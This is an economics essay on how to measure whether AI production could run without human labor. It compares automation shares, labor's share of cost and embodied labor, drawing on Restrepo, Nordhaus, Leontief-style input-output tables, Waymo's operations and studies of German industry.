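This result describes what people would still do once AI could do everything, but it is not evidence that AI is close to that point. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery physical work requires, an assumption that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

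### The reply to Restrepo

Sport is a difficult case for Restrepo's assumption that AI can do all work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that spectators value human struggle and achievement, so no amount of computing power could replace an athlete. They don't think this matters much for growth. They suggest a weaker definition of artificial general intelligence, under which AI only has to do a set of tasks that is sufficient for output to grow without limit.

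One mathematical example is an economy in which even the first small amount of any task adds only a limited amount to output. Scarcity therefore can't make any task infinitely valuable, and growth in a single task is enough to keep total output growing. The share of tasks automated could stay below 100% forever, yet growth wouldn't depend on people.

Thompson and colleagues also give reasons why growth without human labor could be harder than Restrepo's model suggests. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even if machines did all the work. As people get richer, they tend to spend a larger share of their income on health care, entertainment and education, so work that looks supplementary now might not stay that way.

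Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, and this assumption raises the most important doubt about AI's independence. Thompson and colleagues note that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Between 2014 and 2023, language models gained the equivalent of a 45-fold increase in computing power from more efficient hardware and a 22,000-fold increase from better algorithms. Algorithms also eventually reach theoretical limits. Thompson and colleagues want future economic models to account for where computing power comes from.

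That question affects more than the speed of growth. Chips come from factories that need power, materials and repairs. If people were essential to any of that work, computing power would stop growing without them, and Restrepo's model relies on that growth to make people unnecessary.

Slow progress can also leave people in jobs that machines can do. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that it would still make sense for decades to employ people for tasks computer vision can already handle, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. An automation share that counts only what machines actually do would miss this unused ability.

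### The list that matters

Whether work is a bottleneck depends partly on what people want. Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's formula for output combines how tasks produce goods with how much consumers value those goods. That is reasonable for an economy that serves people, but self-sufficient AI would have to keep running even if everyone died. Feeding and sheltering people, which Restrepo counts as bottlenecks, would then no longer matter, and neither would hotels or sport. On the other hand, Restrepo lists design as possibly supplementary, but AI systems would need it to keep improving their chips.

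The list to examine is therefore the AI production chain. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, 60 of them in this chain.

| Human work that remains | Chain tasks done by machines | Other tasks done by machines | Automation share | AI production if everyone died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, sport and other services | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | Continues |
| One essential repair job that machines can't do | 59 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 99% | Eventually stops |
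| Services, plus 40 chain tasks that spare robots could take over at once | 20 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 20% | Continues |

Counting only the 60 chain tasks corrects the first row, where the share becomes 100%, but not the other two. Production would still stop in the economy with a chain share of 98% and continue in the one with a chain share of 33%.

Even in the AI production chain, some human tasks exist only because other people work there. A chip factory needs a canteen, a payroll office and safety training for its staff. If machines took over the jobs on the factory floor, the canteen could close instead of being automated. Counting these tasks separately would exaggerate how much work was left to automate.

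The chain of work behind AI currently includes essential human labor. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports that electrical work makes up an estimated 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data center. Construction workers on these projects earn about 32% more than those on other sites. That premium suggests that companies have no cheap way to do without these workers, though it could simply reflect the rush to build.

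### Skipping the task or handing it over

A task can be essential to a process as people currently run it but unnecessary once the process changes. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had such a task when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some had to wait. These delays added to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily paused the service.

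Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars. After the blackout, it began sending the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. This should reduce the need for confirmation without requiring a machine that can do the confirming.

Physical work offers similar shortcuts. In the debate with Cotra, Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Firms also have a reason to remove a human step that interrupts a series of automated ones, because they would then spend less on checking, as Demirer and colleagues describe.

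Alternatively, one machine might take over many of the remaining tasks at once. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this, in which case the share could jump from well below 100% to almost 100% within a few years. Lee expects specialized machines to remain cheaper for a long time. A robot bolted to a factory floor might do 90% of a task, while a person carries the box of parts to it. Companies would then automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and expand production this way. If Lee is right, the share could remain stable at 99%, with people still needed at every site.

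These possibilities weaken the premise that nothing can soon replace the remaining human work, but they don't refute it. Engineers at Waymo changed the cars' instructions after the blackout exposed the problem. If people disappeared before such a change, the AI systems would have to detect the problem, find a fix and apply it before the stoppage did lasting damage. What counts as "soon" therefore depends on the task. Machines might have months to learn a repair if there were plenty of spare parts, but only minutes to learn how to balance a power grid.

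### Reading the share as remaining work

The premise that we can learn little about the remaining tasks from the share automated needs the most qualification. A rise of only five points, from 90% to 95%, halves the number of human tasks, as does a rise from 0 to 50%.

In Jones and Tonetti's estimates for American business, the share of tasks left to people fell by roughly a third in each of three periods, 1950 to 1975, 1975 to 2000, and 2000 to 2023. By that measure, the pace of automation hardly changed. The automated share rose by 22, 17 and 9 percentage points over the same periods, which makes automation seem to have slowed.

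If that kind of regularity holds, the share can support a forecast. For example, if people do 1,000 tasks and the number halves every three years, it falls by a factor of about ten every ten years.

| Year | Automation share | Human tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 90% | 100 |
| 20 | 99% | 10 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 1 |

The number of human tasks left gives a better forecast than the share automated. The share reaches 90% in year 10, but one human task would still be left 20 years later. Someone who looked only at the share might expect the last 10% to take about one more year, because the first 90% took ten. The forecast also depends on how finely the work is divided. If the same work were listed as 10,000 tasks, reaching the last one would take 40 years instead of 30.

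The best evidence for a steady pace comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, and experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept the results without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of the leading models rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The average failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, the leading models will succeed at 88% to 97% of attempts by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound because they see several reasons progress might slow.

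They also found that long tasks are not much harder for AI than short ones. When a task takes a person ten times as long, AI's success rate is only about 6.6 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 60%. New models improve by similar amounts on short and long tasks. If progress is this even, AI's success on the tasks it already does well is evidence about its performance on the others, contrary to the third premise.

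But Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select only tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of the time. This removed the tasks that would have been hardest, including purely physical work. Their results are therefore good evidence about office work but not about repairing a chip factory.

A model's success rate can also be higher than the share of tasks that need no people, because someone may still have to catch the failures. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) tested AI models on the reviews a company might carry out before it buys or builds software, using 300 made-up projects. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 95% of the individual reviews right. But a project needs five or six reviews on average, and the model got all of them right for only 77% of projects, close to the 75% expected if its errors fell at random.

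The cases that AI fails at may also take up much of the working time. Suppose 95 of every 100 cases take a person one hour each and the other five take 19 hours each. Automating the 95 easy cases removes only half of the working time, and if people need an hour to check each of them, no time is saved. Canale derives a general condition for when checking cancels the savings and concludes that automating most cases can even increase total human work.

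### Why the last tasks are different

The tasks people still do are not a random sample of all tasks. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) observes that designers who try to eliminate the operator leave behind the tasks they "cannot think how to automate". Operators mostly watch a process that runs by itself, and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but they have had little practice. For this reason, Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

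Bainbridge also mentions human work that remains because automating it may cost more than the product justifies, or because the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system with no people in it. These reasons resemble Restrepo's, and they don't imply that production depends on people. At the same 90% automation share, production depends on people if nobody knows how to automate the remaining tasks, but it may not if nobody has bothered to automate them.

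### Waymo's last 1%

Driverless cars show how hard it can be to predict when even a single task will be fully automated. Lee recalls that ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly and observers thought they could extrapolate to when it would reach 99.99%, but that date turned out to be very hard to predict.

Going from 99% to 99.99% means cutting failures a hundredfold, or halving them more than six times. If each "case" were a whole trip, a service with half a million trips a week would go from 5,000 failures a week to 50. So the forecasters could have known that much work remained, but not how long each halving would take or how few failures would be acceptable.

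Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, calls the process a "march of nines". In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalls a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014 that made the technology seem very close. But a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy estimates that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, Waymo's two nines would have taken between three and five years.

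Construction zones are a tiny part of all driving, but Waymo's cars still had trouble with them, and that was enough to close every freeway to the service. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the company stopped the rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, then resumed them in late July. On November 5, three cars drove into another construction closure. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company from its freeways from November 11, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. Its cars still make more than half a million trips a week on other streets.

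Waymo also still relies on some people while its cars are driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty in February for 3,000 vehicles. The assistants respond when a car requests information, and the car can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. Karpathy, who has no inside knowledge of Waymo, suspected that companies had moved the human driver "to somewhere where you can't see them". One assistant for every 43 cars suggests that most of the driver's work is gone rather than moved. But the blackout showed that a small amount of human help can become important everywhere at once, so the assistants' average workload is a poor guide to what would happen without them.

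Other work might not follow the same path as driving. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade went into teaching cars to perceive their surroundings and to have some common sense, which newer AI models already have to some extent. Moving AI into a new field might then be more like bringing a driverless car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because language models still make many mistakes. A bad driving mistake may also kill someone, while a chip factory can throw away a faulty chip and make another, so some tasks in the AI production chain may need far less reliability than driving does.

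### The version that survives

AI depends on human labor if its production chain contains even one essential task that only people can do and that machines could neither learn nor work around before production broke down. This is true even if machines do everything else and the other remaining human tasks aren't essential, as some aren't. The share of tasks automated doesn't show whether such a task exists, since there may be one when the share is high and none when it is low.

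The premise about difficulty holds only in a weaker form. If researchers kept a fixed list of tasks in the AI production chain and found that people did 100 of them in one year, 50 two years later and 25 two years after that, they could reasonably expect about 12 after another two years. The trend would be useful evidence of progress, but they wouldn't know which 12 tasks would remain, or whether machines would take decades to learn one of them.

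## Labor's share of cost as a measure of dependence

Labor's share of cost, the fraction of total production cost paid to workers, avoids several faults of the automation share. It weights each task by its current cost, so scarce human work counts for much more than work that machines have made almost free. Splitting one human task into ten smaller ones doesn't change it, because the same people still earn the same pay. It also includes paid work that nobody listed as a task, such as checking what AI agents have done.

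If machines could do the work without people, we would expect employers to pay little for human labor and labor's share to approach zero. The economist William Nordhaus built a test on this expectation.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in US data for signs of a "singularity", a point after which economic growth accelerates without limit because computers have replaced people. Humans would then make no difference to how the economy performed. Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021.

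In the model, labor grows slowly, while "information capital" such as computers and software improves quickly. The outcome depends on σ, which here measures how easily information capital can replace labor. As in the model of tasks, improving information capital pushes capital's share of income toward zero if σ is below 1 and toward 100% if σ is above 1. If σ is above 1, growth also keeps accelerating, because the economy can use its output to make more information capital. In a simulation with σ at 1.25, capital's share was about 80% when growth passed 20% a year, which is Nordhaus's threshold for the singularity.

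Nordhaus tested for six signs of this in data that ended around 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| σ between labor and capital is above 1 | Ambiguous (estimates were close to 1) |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | Negative (1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014) |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive (almost half a point a year since 2000) |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Negative |
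| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive |
| Poor measurement is hiding fast productivity growth | Negative |

If the trend since 2000 continued, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

Labor's share has since fallen further. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7% in US businesses outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). (Jones and Tonetti's 58% for 2023 uses a different measure, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.) Nordhaus counted all other income as capital's, which would make capital's share 47.3%. At the old trend of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096, almost exactly when Nordhaus expected.

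But the date when capital's share would reach 80% is very sensitive to the trend. Labor's share was 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), a full point lower than six months earlier. If that pace continued, capital's share would reach 80% in the early 2040s, but two quarters are far too short a period for a forecast. The test for faster productivity growth also looks less negative than it did. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

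The 80% threshold marks the start of very fast growth, not independence from people. With σ at 1.25, people are never essential in Nordhaus's model. If they all stopped working, output would fall by two-thirds when capital's share was 80% and by 98% at today's share, but machines would still produce something. Suppose instead that σ is 0.5 and machines do 99% of tasks. Capital's share could then be 99%, well past the threshold, but output would still fall to zero without people.

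### Small losses and large ones

A cost share can't distinguish between these economies because it measures only the effect of losing a little labor. In a competitive market, workers with the same skill all earn what one more of them would add, even if each would be worth far more when only a few were left.

The economist Charles Hulten proved a general version of this in 1978. In an efficient economy, Hulten's theorem relates a small change in one industry's productivity to a change in total output:

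% change in output = (industry's sales / GDP) × % change in the industry's productivity

How much output changes when the amount of labor changes depends on labor's share of income rather than the industry's sales share. If labor's share is 10%, losing 1% of workers reduces output by about 0.1%.

Walmart and the US electricity industry each have sales of roughly 3% of GDP. Baqaee and Farhi (2017) point out in slides for *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that, by Hulten's theorem, shocks to the two are therefore equally important. That is reasonable for a shock of 1%. But if Walmart closed, its customers could shop elsewhere, whereas if the power went out, almost every business would stop. The theorem is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small changes from today's level of production but can be far off for large ones.

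The error can be large even when most of the supply remains. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) find that allowing for the curve almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. When an input with few substitutes becomes scarce, its price rises by more than its quantity falls, so its share of spending goes up and each further loss does more damage than the last. The Baumol effect works in a similar way over decades, and Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

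The small model of tasks and machine capacity shows what happens when the losses continue until nobody is left. Suppose machines do 90% of the tasks, σ is 0.5 and labor's share is 10%. If a fraction L of the workers remain and spread themselves over all the human tasks, output falls to this fraction of its old level:

1 / (0.9 + 0.1/L)

The table compares the loss of output with a linear extrapolation from labor's 10% share, and with the loss for two other values of σ. Labor's share starts at 10% in every column.

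| Workers who leave | Straight-line reading | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| 90% | 9% | 13% | 21% | 47% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 17% | 37% | 91% |
| 100% | 10% | 19% | 100% | 100% |

With σ at 0.5, the economy can lose half its workers and still produce 91% of its old output. Most of the loss in output comes later, when few people are left to do the human tasks. Their wage rises from 1 at the start to 28 when 90% of the workers have gone, and to 84 when 99% have gone. By then labor's share has risen from 10% to 92%, although production depended on people just as completely before anyone left.

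The starting share does affect how soon the losses become serious. If that share had been 93%, as it is in the same model with much better machines, losing half the workers would have cut output by 48% instead of 9%.

The straight-line figure is also a useful minimum, because if markets are competitive and workers don't become less valuable as others leave, removing everyone must reduce output by at least labor's share. A share of 60% would therefore be good evidence that the economy would immediately lose most of its output without people, but a share of 10% is much less informative because the loss could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

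Even the σ = 0.5 column may understate how much output would fall if half the workers left, because it assumes that those who stay can do any of the human tasks. If those who left included everyone able to do one essential task, output would fall to zero at once, as the unloading of container ships did when Rotterdam's lashers went on strike.

### Essential workers who cost little

Pay depends on how easily an employer can replace a worker with another person, which has little to do with whether a machine could do the job. Suppose a data center earns $1 million a day and needs one person on site to replace failed parts. Thousands of people nearby could do this, so the job pays $300 a day, or 0.03% of the data center's income. The data center could still fill the job if 99% of those people moved away, but if all of them left, it would eventually earn nothing because no one replaced the failed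 parts.

If only one person in the world could do the job, that person could demand almost the whole $1 million. Labor's share would then rise from 0.03% to close to 100%, even though the work and the machines would be the same.

This failure is especially relevant to Cotra's example of AI directing unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Billions of people could do such work, so it might pay very little. Labor's share of the cost of making chips could then be tiny even if the factories couldn't run for long without these workers.

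Labor's share excludes unpaid work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly US figures, for example, include the hours of people who work unpaid in a family business but no estimated pay for them, according to the notes to the September edition of *Productivity and Costs*.

### Before and after machines learn the last task

Suppose again that machines become independent of human labor overnight. On Monday, they do 90% of the tasks and can't do the rest. By Tuesday, they can do every task, and a unit of machine capacity does as much as a unit of labor. The table shows labor's share of cost on each day, and how much output would fall if all workers left, for three levels of machine capacity (k).

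| k | Labor's share on Monday | Labor's share on Tuesday | Loss without people on Monday | Loss without people on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 81 | 50% | 1.2% | 100% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |

When k is 9, labor's share doesn't show how dependence differs between the two days. It is 10% on both, and output and wages are also the same. People may even keep doing the same tenth of the tasks, since people and machines cost the same. But without people, production would stop on Monday and fall by only a tenth on Tuesday.

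When k is 1,000, labor's share of cost changes enormously, but the change does not help predict independence, because the share is highest just before people stop being essential. Someone who expected the share to decline steadily as independence approached would conclude at that point that independence was far away.

Restrepo finds a similar peak and fall in pay for individual skills. In one of the model's two kinds of transition to artificial general intelligence, a lack of good enough algorithms holds automation back. Workers with a skill that machines haven't learned can then earn a large premium, because firms have no other way to get essential work done. The premium disappears when machines learn the last task that requires the skill. For example, people might earn $2,000 an hour for a repair that only they can do. If a new AI system can then do an hour's worth of this work with $500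 of computing power, their pay drops to $500 an hour.

If computing power is scarce instead, neither wages nor labor's share would change on the day machines first became able to do the repair. Firms would leave it to people until the wage had risen to the cost of the computing power needed. After that, wages would follow the cost of computing.

A fall in pay for a scarce skill could therefore mean that machines have learned it. But pay might also fall because more people had trained for the job or because demand for the work had dropped. A high wage is also ambiguous, because it gives AI companies a strong reason to automate the work but could equally mean that they have tried for years and failed.

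### Wages after people stop being essential

On Tuesday, labor's share equals the loss of output without people in every row of the table. This is because machines can then replace people at everything, so total output depends on the sum of what the two can do. In the long run Restrepo's economy works in the same way. If AI does some of every kind of work, output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Let Q be the economy's computing power and H the computing power needed to do all the work that people do. If each unit produces the same output, labor's share is H/(Q + H). When computers can do nine times as much as people, labor's share is 10%, and losing all human labor would cut output by 10%. A labor share of 10% can therefore occur with complete dependence on labor, as in the example with σ at 0.5, or with very little, as in this example.

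Labor's share falls toward zero in this economy only because Q keeps growing. If people stopped building data centers when Q was nine times H, labor would keep earning 10% of income even though the economy could run without it. If we waited for labor's share to reach zero before calling the economy independent of people, computing power would have to become practically unlimited first, long after people had stopped being essential.

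That could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. The computers together would then match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, while there are about 8 billion people. Even if AI could do every kind of work tomorrow, its computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold before labor's share was certain to be below half in the model. The growth needed could be much smaller, since AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same work. But on this calculation, people could still earn most of the income even when machines can do every kind of work.

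A small labor share also wouldn't have to mean low wages. Restrepo shows that if labor and computing power were the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high as before artificial general intelligence. A small group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much per person as they did in the old economy. If that increased output, a competitive economy would already have moved them there, so they must be producing at least as much in their current jobs. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy that AI companies are competing for.

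In Restrepo's model, wages eventually stop rising with output because the cost of computing caps them. In Nordhaus's simulation, wage growth accelerates, reaching 200% a year after 80 years, even though capital takes almost all the income. The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, σ. Machines in the simulation are good but imperfect substitutes for people, so the few human contributions become extremely valuable. Wages are therefore no better a guide to independence than labor's share.

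### Profits, prices and consumer services

Official statistics don't directly measure how much output depends on labor, so the published figures show labor's share of income, which includes profits. Nordhaus notes that the two would match under perfect competition. Suppose a company has costs of $100, half of them wages, and sells its output for $100. If a competitor closes and the company raises its price to $125, labor's share of its income falls from 50% to 40%. Labor's share of cost is still 50%, and the same people and machines do the same work.

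Rising prices and profits contributed to the record low in labor's share in 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' September release, labor costs per unit of output in US businesses rose at an annual rate of 1.2% in the second quarter, while the price of that output rose at a rate of 7.4%. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose at a rate of 43%. Hours worked also increased slightly, so the fall in labor's share wasn't caused by employers using fewer hours of human work. The fall therefore isn't evidence that businesses had become more able to manage without workers, though AI may have contributed to the profits.

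Labor's share also depends on how it is defined. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all US income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 with a share below half. The 52.7% figure is higher partly because it adds an estimate of what business owners earn for their own work, assuming they make as much per hour as employees. It also excludes government, nonprofit organizations and the value of living in a home one owns. Nordhaus preferred business figures for that reason, and warned that housing and measurement errors might account for much of the rise in capital's share.

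Labor's share of national income can stay almost the same when AI production stops using human labor. Suppose the AI production chain receives 10% of a country's income and pays 5% of that to workers, while the rest of the economy pays 60% of its income to workers. Labor's share for the whole country is 54.5%. If the AI production chain stopped using people altogether, that share would fall to 54%. Labor's share in American businesses fell by more than that between the first and second quarters of 2026, from 53.7% to 52.8%. If the owners of the chain then spent more of their income on consumer services such as restaurants, concerts and personal care, the national share could rise.

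## Labor embodied in the whole supply chain

A company's labor costs don't include the wages its suppliers pay. A chip factory with no employees would have a labor share of zero, yet it might still depend on miners, repair crews at power plants and the people who build its machines. A factory with employees could even reach a labor share of zero by moving them to a contractor, who would bill the factory for the same work.

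Embodied labor is all the human working time needed to make a product and every input to it. Moving staff to a contractor doesn't change it, because the same people still work the same hours. Unlike labor's share of cost, it also doesn't depend on pay, so an hour of work counts the same whether it costs $5 or $500.

### Adding up the hours

The calculation starts with the hours people work in the factory that makes the product. It then adds the hours worked to make the factory's inputs, the hours worked to make the inputs to those inputs, and so on. In an economy that produces more than it uses up, the later rounds shrink toward zero, so the sum is finite.

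Suppose an economy has three sectors. A unit of chips needs 0.2 units of power and 0.5 units of materials. A unit of materials needs 0.2 units of power, and a unit of power needs 0.1 units of materials. Machines run the chip factories and power plants entirely on their own. Only the materials sector employs people, who work 0.1 hours per unit of materials.

| Step up the supply chain | Power needed | Materials needed | Hours of labor |
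|---|---|---|---|
| Making one unit of chips | | | 0 |
| Inputs to the chips | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Inputs to those inputs | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| One step further | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Another step | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| All remaining steps | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Total | 0.306 | 0.531 | 0.053 |

A unit of chips therefore embodies about 0.053 hours of labor, or just over three minutes, although the chip factory employs nobody. A unit of power embodies about 0.01 hours of labor, because power plants use materials.

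To write this as a formula, let A be the table of inputs, in which each column lists what one unit of a product requires. Let l be the list of hours worked directly per unit in each sector, and v the list of embodied hours. Multiplying by A moves one step up the supply chain, so:

v = l + lA + lA² + lA³ + ... = l(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. The formula is the matrix version of the rule that 1 + a + a² + ... equals 1/(1 − a) when a is between 0 and 1. Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. Adding the results for different sectors would double-count labor, because the same hour of work in the materials sector counts toward materials, power and chips.

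The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev published equations of this kind in 1898, according to a history of the subject by Kurz and Salvadori. Dmitriev showed that the labor embodied in a product depends only on current methods of production, so we don't have to trace every machine back to the workers who built its predecessors. If robots now build robots without human help, a new robot embodies no labor, even though people built the first robots.

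The data came later, after Wassily Leontief moved to Harvard in 1932 and began constructing input-output tables of the American economy, which record what each industry buys from every other. Leontief had studied in Berlin under an economist strongly influenced by Dmitriev. Luigi Pasinetti's *The Notion of Vertical Integration in Economic Analysis* (1973) then developed the idea of a vertically integrated sector, which includes all the labor behind one final product, in whatever industry it is done. A miner's working day might therefore belong partly to the chip sector and partly to the car sector.

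### Goods made by machines alone

Dmitriev also imagined an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines. In *Robots and Capitalism* (1985), the economist Ian Steedman worked out a numerical example of how an economy might reach that point. Steedman was replying to Tessa Morris-Suzuki, who had argued that fully automated manufacturing could stay profitable only if people still worked on software.

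| Sector | Software used | Hardware used | Labor used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Consumer good | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The three sectors use up all the software and hardware they make, so their only net output is one unit of the consumer good. People work only on software, but the unit of the consumer good still embodies one unit of labor. A unit of hardware embodies a third of a unit of labor, the same as a unit of software.

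If machines took over the software work too, embodied labor would fall to zero in all three sectors at once. Profits would continue, and if wages had taken half of the economy's net output, the profit rate would rise from 13% to 32% per production period. Steady profits and positive prices therefore don't show that people are contributing anything.

The 32% rate of profit also matters for self-sufficient AI because it is the rate at which Steedman's automated economy could grow with no people involved. Kurz and Salvadori describe a result by Georg von Charasoff, who worked on these problems before the First World War, that an economy grows at its rate of profit if owners reinvest all their profits and the sectors are in the right proportions. Steedman's economy could stop making the consumer good, put all its output back into software and hardware, and have 32% more of both after every period.

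Zero embodied labor doesn't guarantee that an economy can sustain itself. Suppose the hardware sector made only 5 units from the same inputs instead of 8. Nobody would work in the economy, but it would use up software and hardware faster than it could replace them. Even with the best proportions of the two, it would shrink by about 11% per period. Self-sufficient AI would need a production chain that uses no essential human labor and produces more than it uses up. An input-output table can help check both conditions.

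### Few hours, complete dependence

Embodied labor is a poor measure of dependence when it is above zero, because it measures how much people work but not whether anything could replace them. In the three-sector example, suppose the people in the materials sector do one essential job that no machine can do, and better tools let them do it in a tenth of the time. The labor embodied in a unit of chips falls from 0.053 hours to 0.0053, but production would still stop if those people left.

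| Situation in the materials sector | Hours embodied in a unit of chips | Chip production if the workers leave |
|---|---|---|
| People do an essential job that machines can't do | 0.053 | Stops once stocks run out |
| They do the same job in a tenth of the time | 0.0053 | Stops once stocks run out |
| Enough robots that can do the job are standing by | 0.0053 | Continues |
| The robots do the job | 0 | Continues |

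Chip production stops depending on people between the second and third rows, but embodied labor doesn't change there. It falls between the third and fourth rows, when the company starts using the robots, which could be years later if people remain cheaper. Hours fall most between the first two rows, where dependence doesn't change.

More detailed data wouldn't solve this problem, because the formula assumes that each sector uses its inputs in fixed proportions, as if σ (the elasticity of substitution) were zero. Taken literally, this means chip production would stop without the mining company's receptionist, just as it would without the miners. Because the formula treats every worker in the table as essential, it can't identify which workers production actually depends on.

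A reading of zero is much more informative. If nobody worked in the AI production chain, removing everyone could hardly interrupt it. But a table usually covers a single year, so it might miss a crew called in once every fifteen years to rebuild a furnace. It would also miss unpaid work.

### Estimates for German industry

Researchers have calculated embodied labor for whole countries and for some products, mostly to study trade and inequality. In *Labour productivity gains or offshoring?*, Godé, Mair and Gómez-Baggethun (2026) asked whether German industry had become more productive or had just moved work abroad. They combined OECD tables of trade between industries in 76 countries with the number of people each industry employs.

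By one estimate, about 45 million people worked in Germany in 2020, and German production required another 21 million abroad. In 1995, the figures were 38 million and 19 million. The foreign share of labor is highest in manufacturing, where it exceeds 40% in six sectors, and lowest in services such as health and education, at about 11%.

Most of the productivity gains reflected real savings in labor. In 17 of the 20 sectors, the labor embodied in each unit of output fell between 1995 and 2020. It fell by more than half in information and communication and by about a third in transport equipment. In most sectors, moving work abroad explained only a small part of the rise in output per German worker, though in mining it explained about a fifth.

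The number of people needed for German production still rose from 57 million to 66 million, because output grew faster than the labor per unit fell. The same could happen with AI. If the labor embodied in each unit of computing power fell to a fifth of its current level while the amount of computing power grew tenfold, supplying it would take twice as many people.

The most concrete estimate is for cars. Pérez-Sánchez and Aguilar-Hernandez, in *"Made in Germany"?*, calculated that producing a vehicle in Germany takes about 1,400 hours of work, roughly what a German worker does in a year. They used the EXIOBASE database, which divides each economy into 163 sectors, and applied the Leontief inverse to the world's purchases of German vehicles.

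In 2018, 54% of those hours took place outside Germany, but workers in Germany received 73% of the pay. An hour of work in Germany was therefore paid about three times as much as an hour abroad. Measuring German carmaking's dependence on foreign workers by labor costs would give 27%, half their share of the hours.

The choice of product also matters. Godé and colleagues found very little labor embodied in clothes produced in Germany, because Germans mostly buy clothes made elsewhere. A country that imported its chips could similarly report very little labor in its own chip production. A measure of how much labor AI depends on has to include the labor of making its chips, in whatever country they are made.

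*Tracing the Computer System Supply Chain*, by Jain, Gunhal and colleagues, tracks the money, greenhouse gases and ore involved in producing computers, chips and other electronics, but not the labor. It uses the Eora database, which covers 15,909 sectors across 190 countries, or about 84 per country on average. It finds that final demand is concentrated in a few places, notably China, the United States and several European countries, while the ores come mainly from South America, Africa and Asia. The same method would give embodied hours if it used hours worked per unit of output instead of emissions per unit of output.

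### What the tables leave out

Most input-output tables don't count machines and buildings as inputs to the products they help make. OECD (2025) counts spending on them, called gross fixed capital formation, as final demand, along with purchases by households and governments. The people who build a lithography machine still appear in the data, but the calculation doesn't assign their work to the chips it makes. Godé and colleagues couldn't correct for this and warn that a correction could change their results significantly.

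In the three-sector example, suppose making each unit of chips also wears out a thousandth of a machine that takes people 100 hours to build. This adds 0.1 hours of labor per unit, raising the true total from 0.053 to 0.153 hours, so a standard table would miss about two-thirds of the labor. If robots then took over the materials sector, the table would show no human labor, but chip production would still stop when the machines wore out unless people built new ones.

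For AI, the omission would be even larger, because chips count as capital once a company installs them in a data center, as do the building and the power plant that supplies it. A standard calculation of the labor behind a year of AI computing would include the work of running the data center, making repairs and producing fuel for the power plant, but not the work of making the chips.

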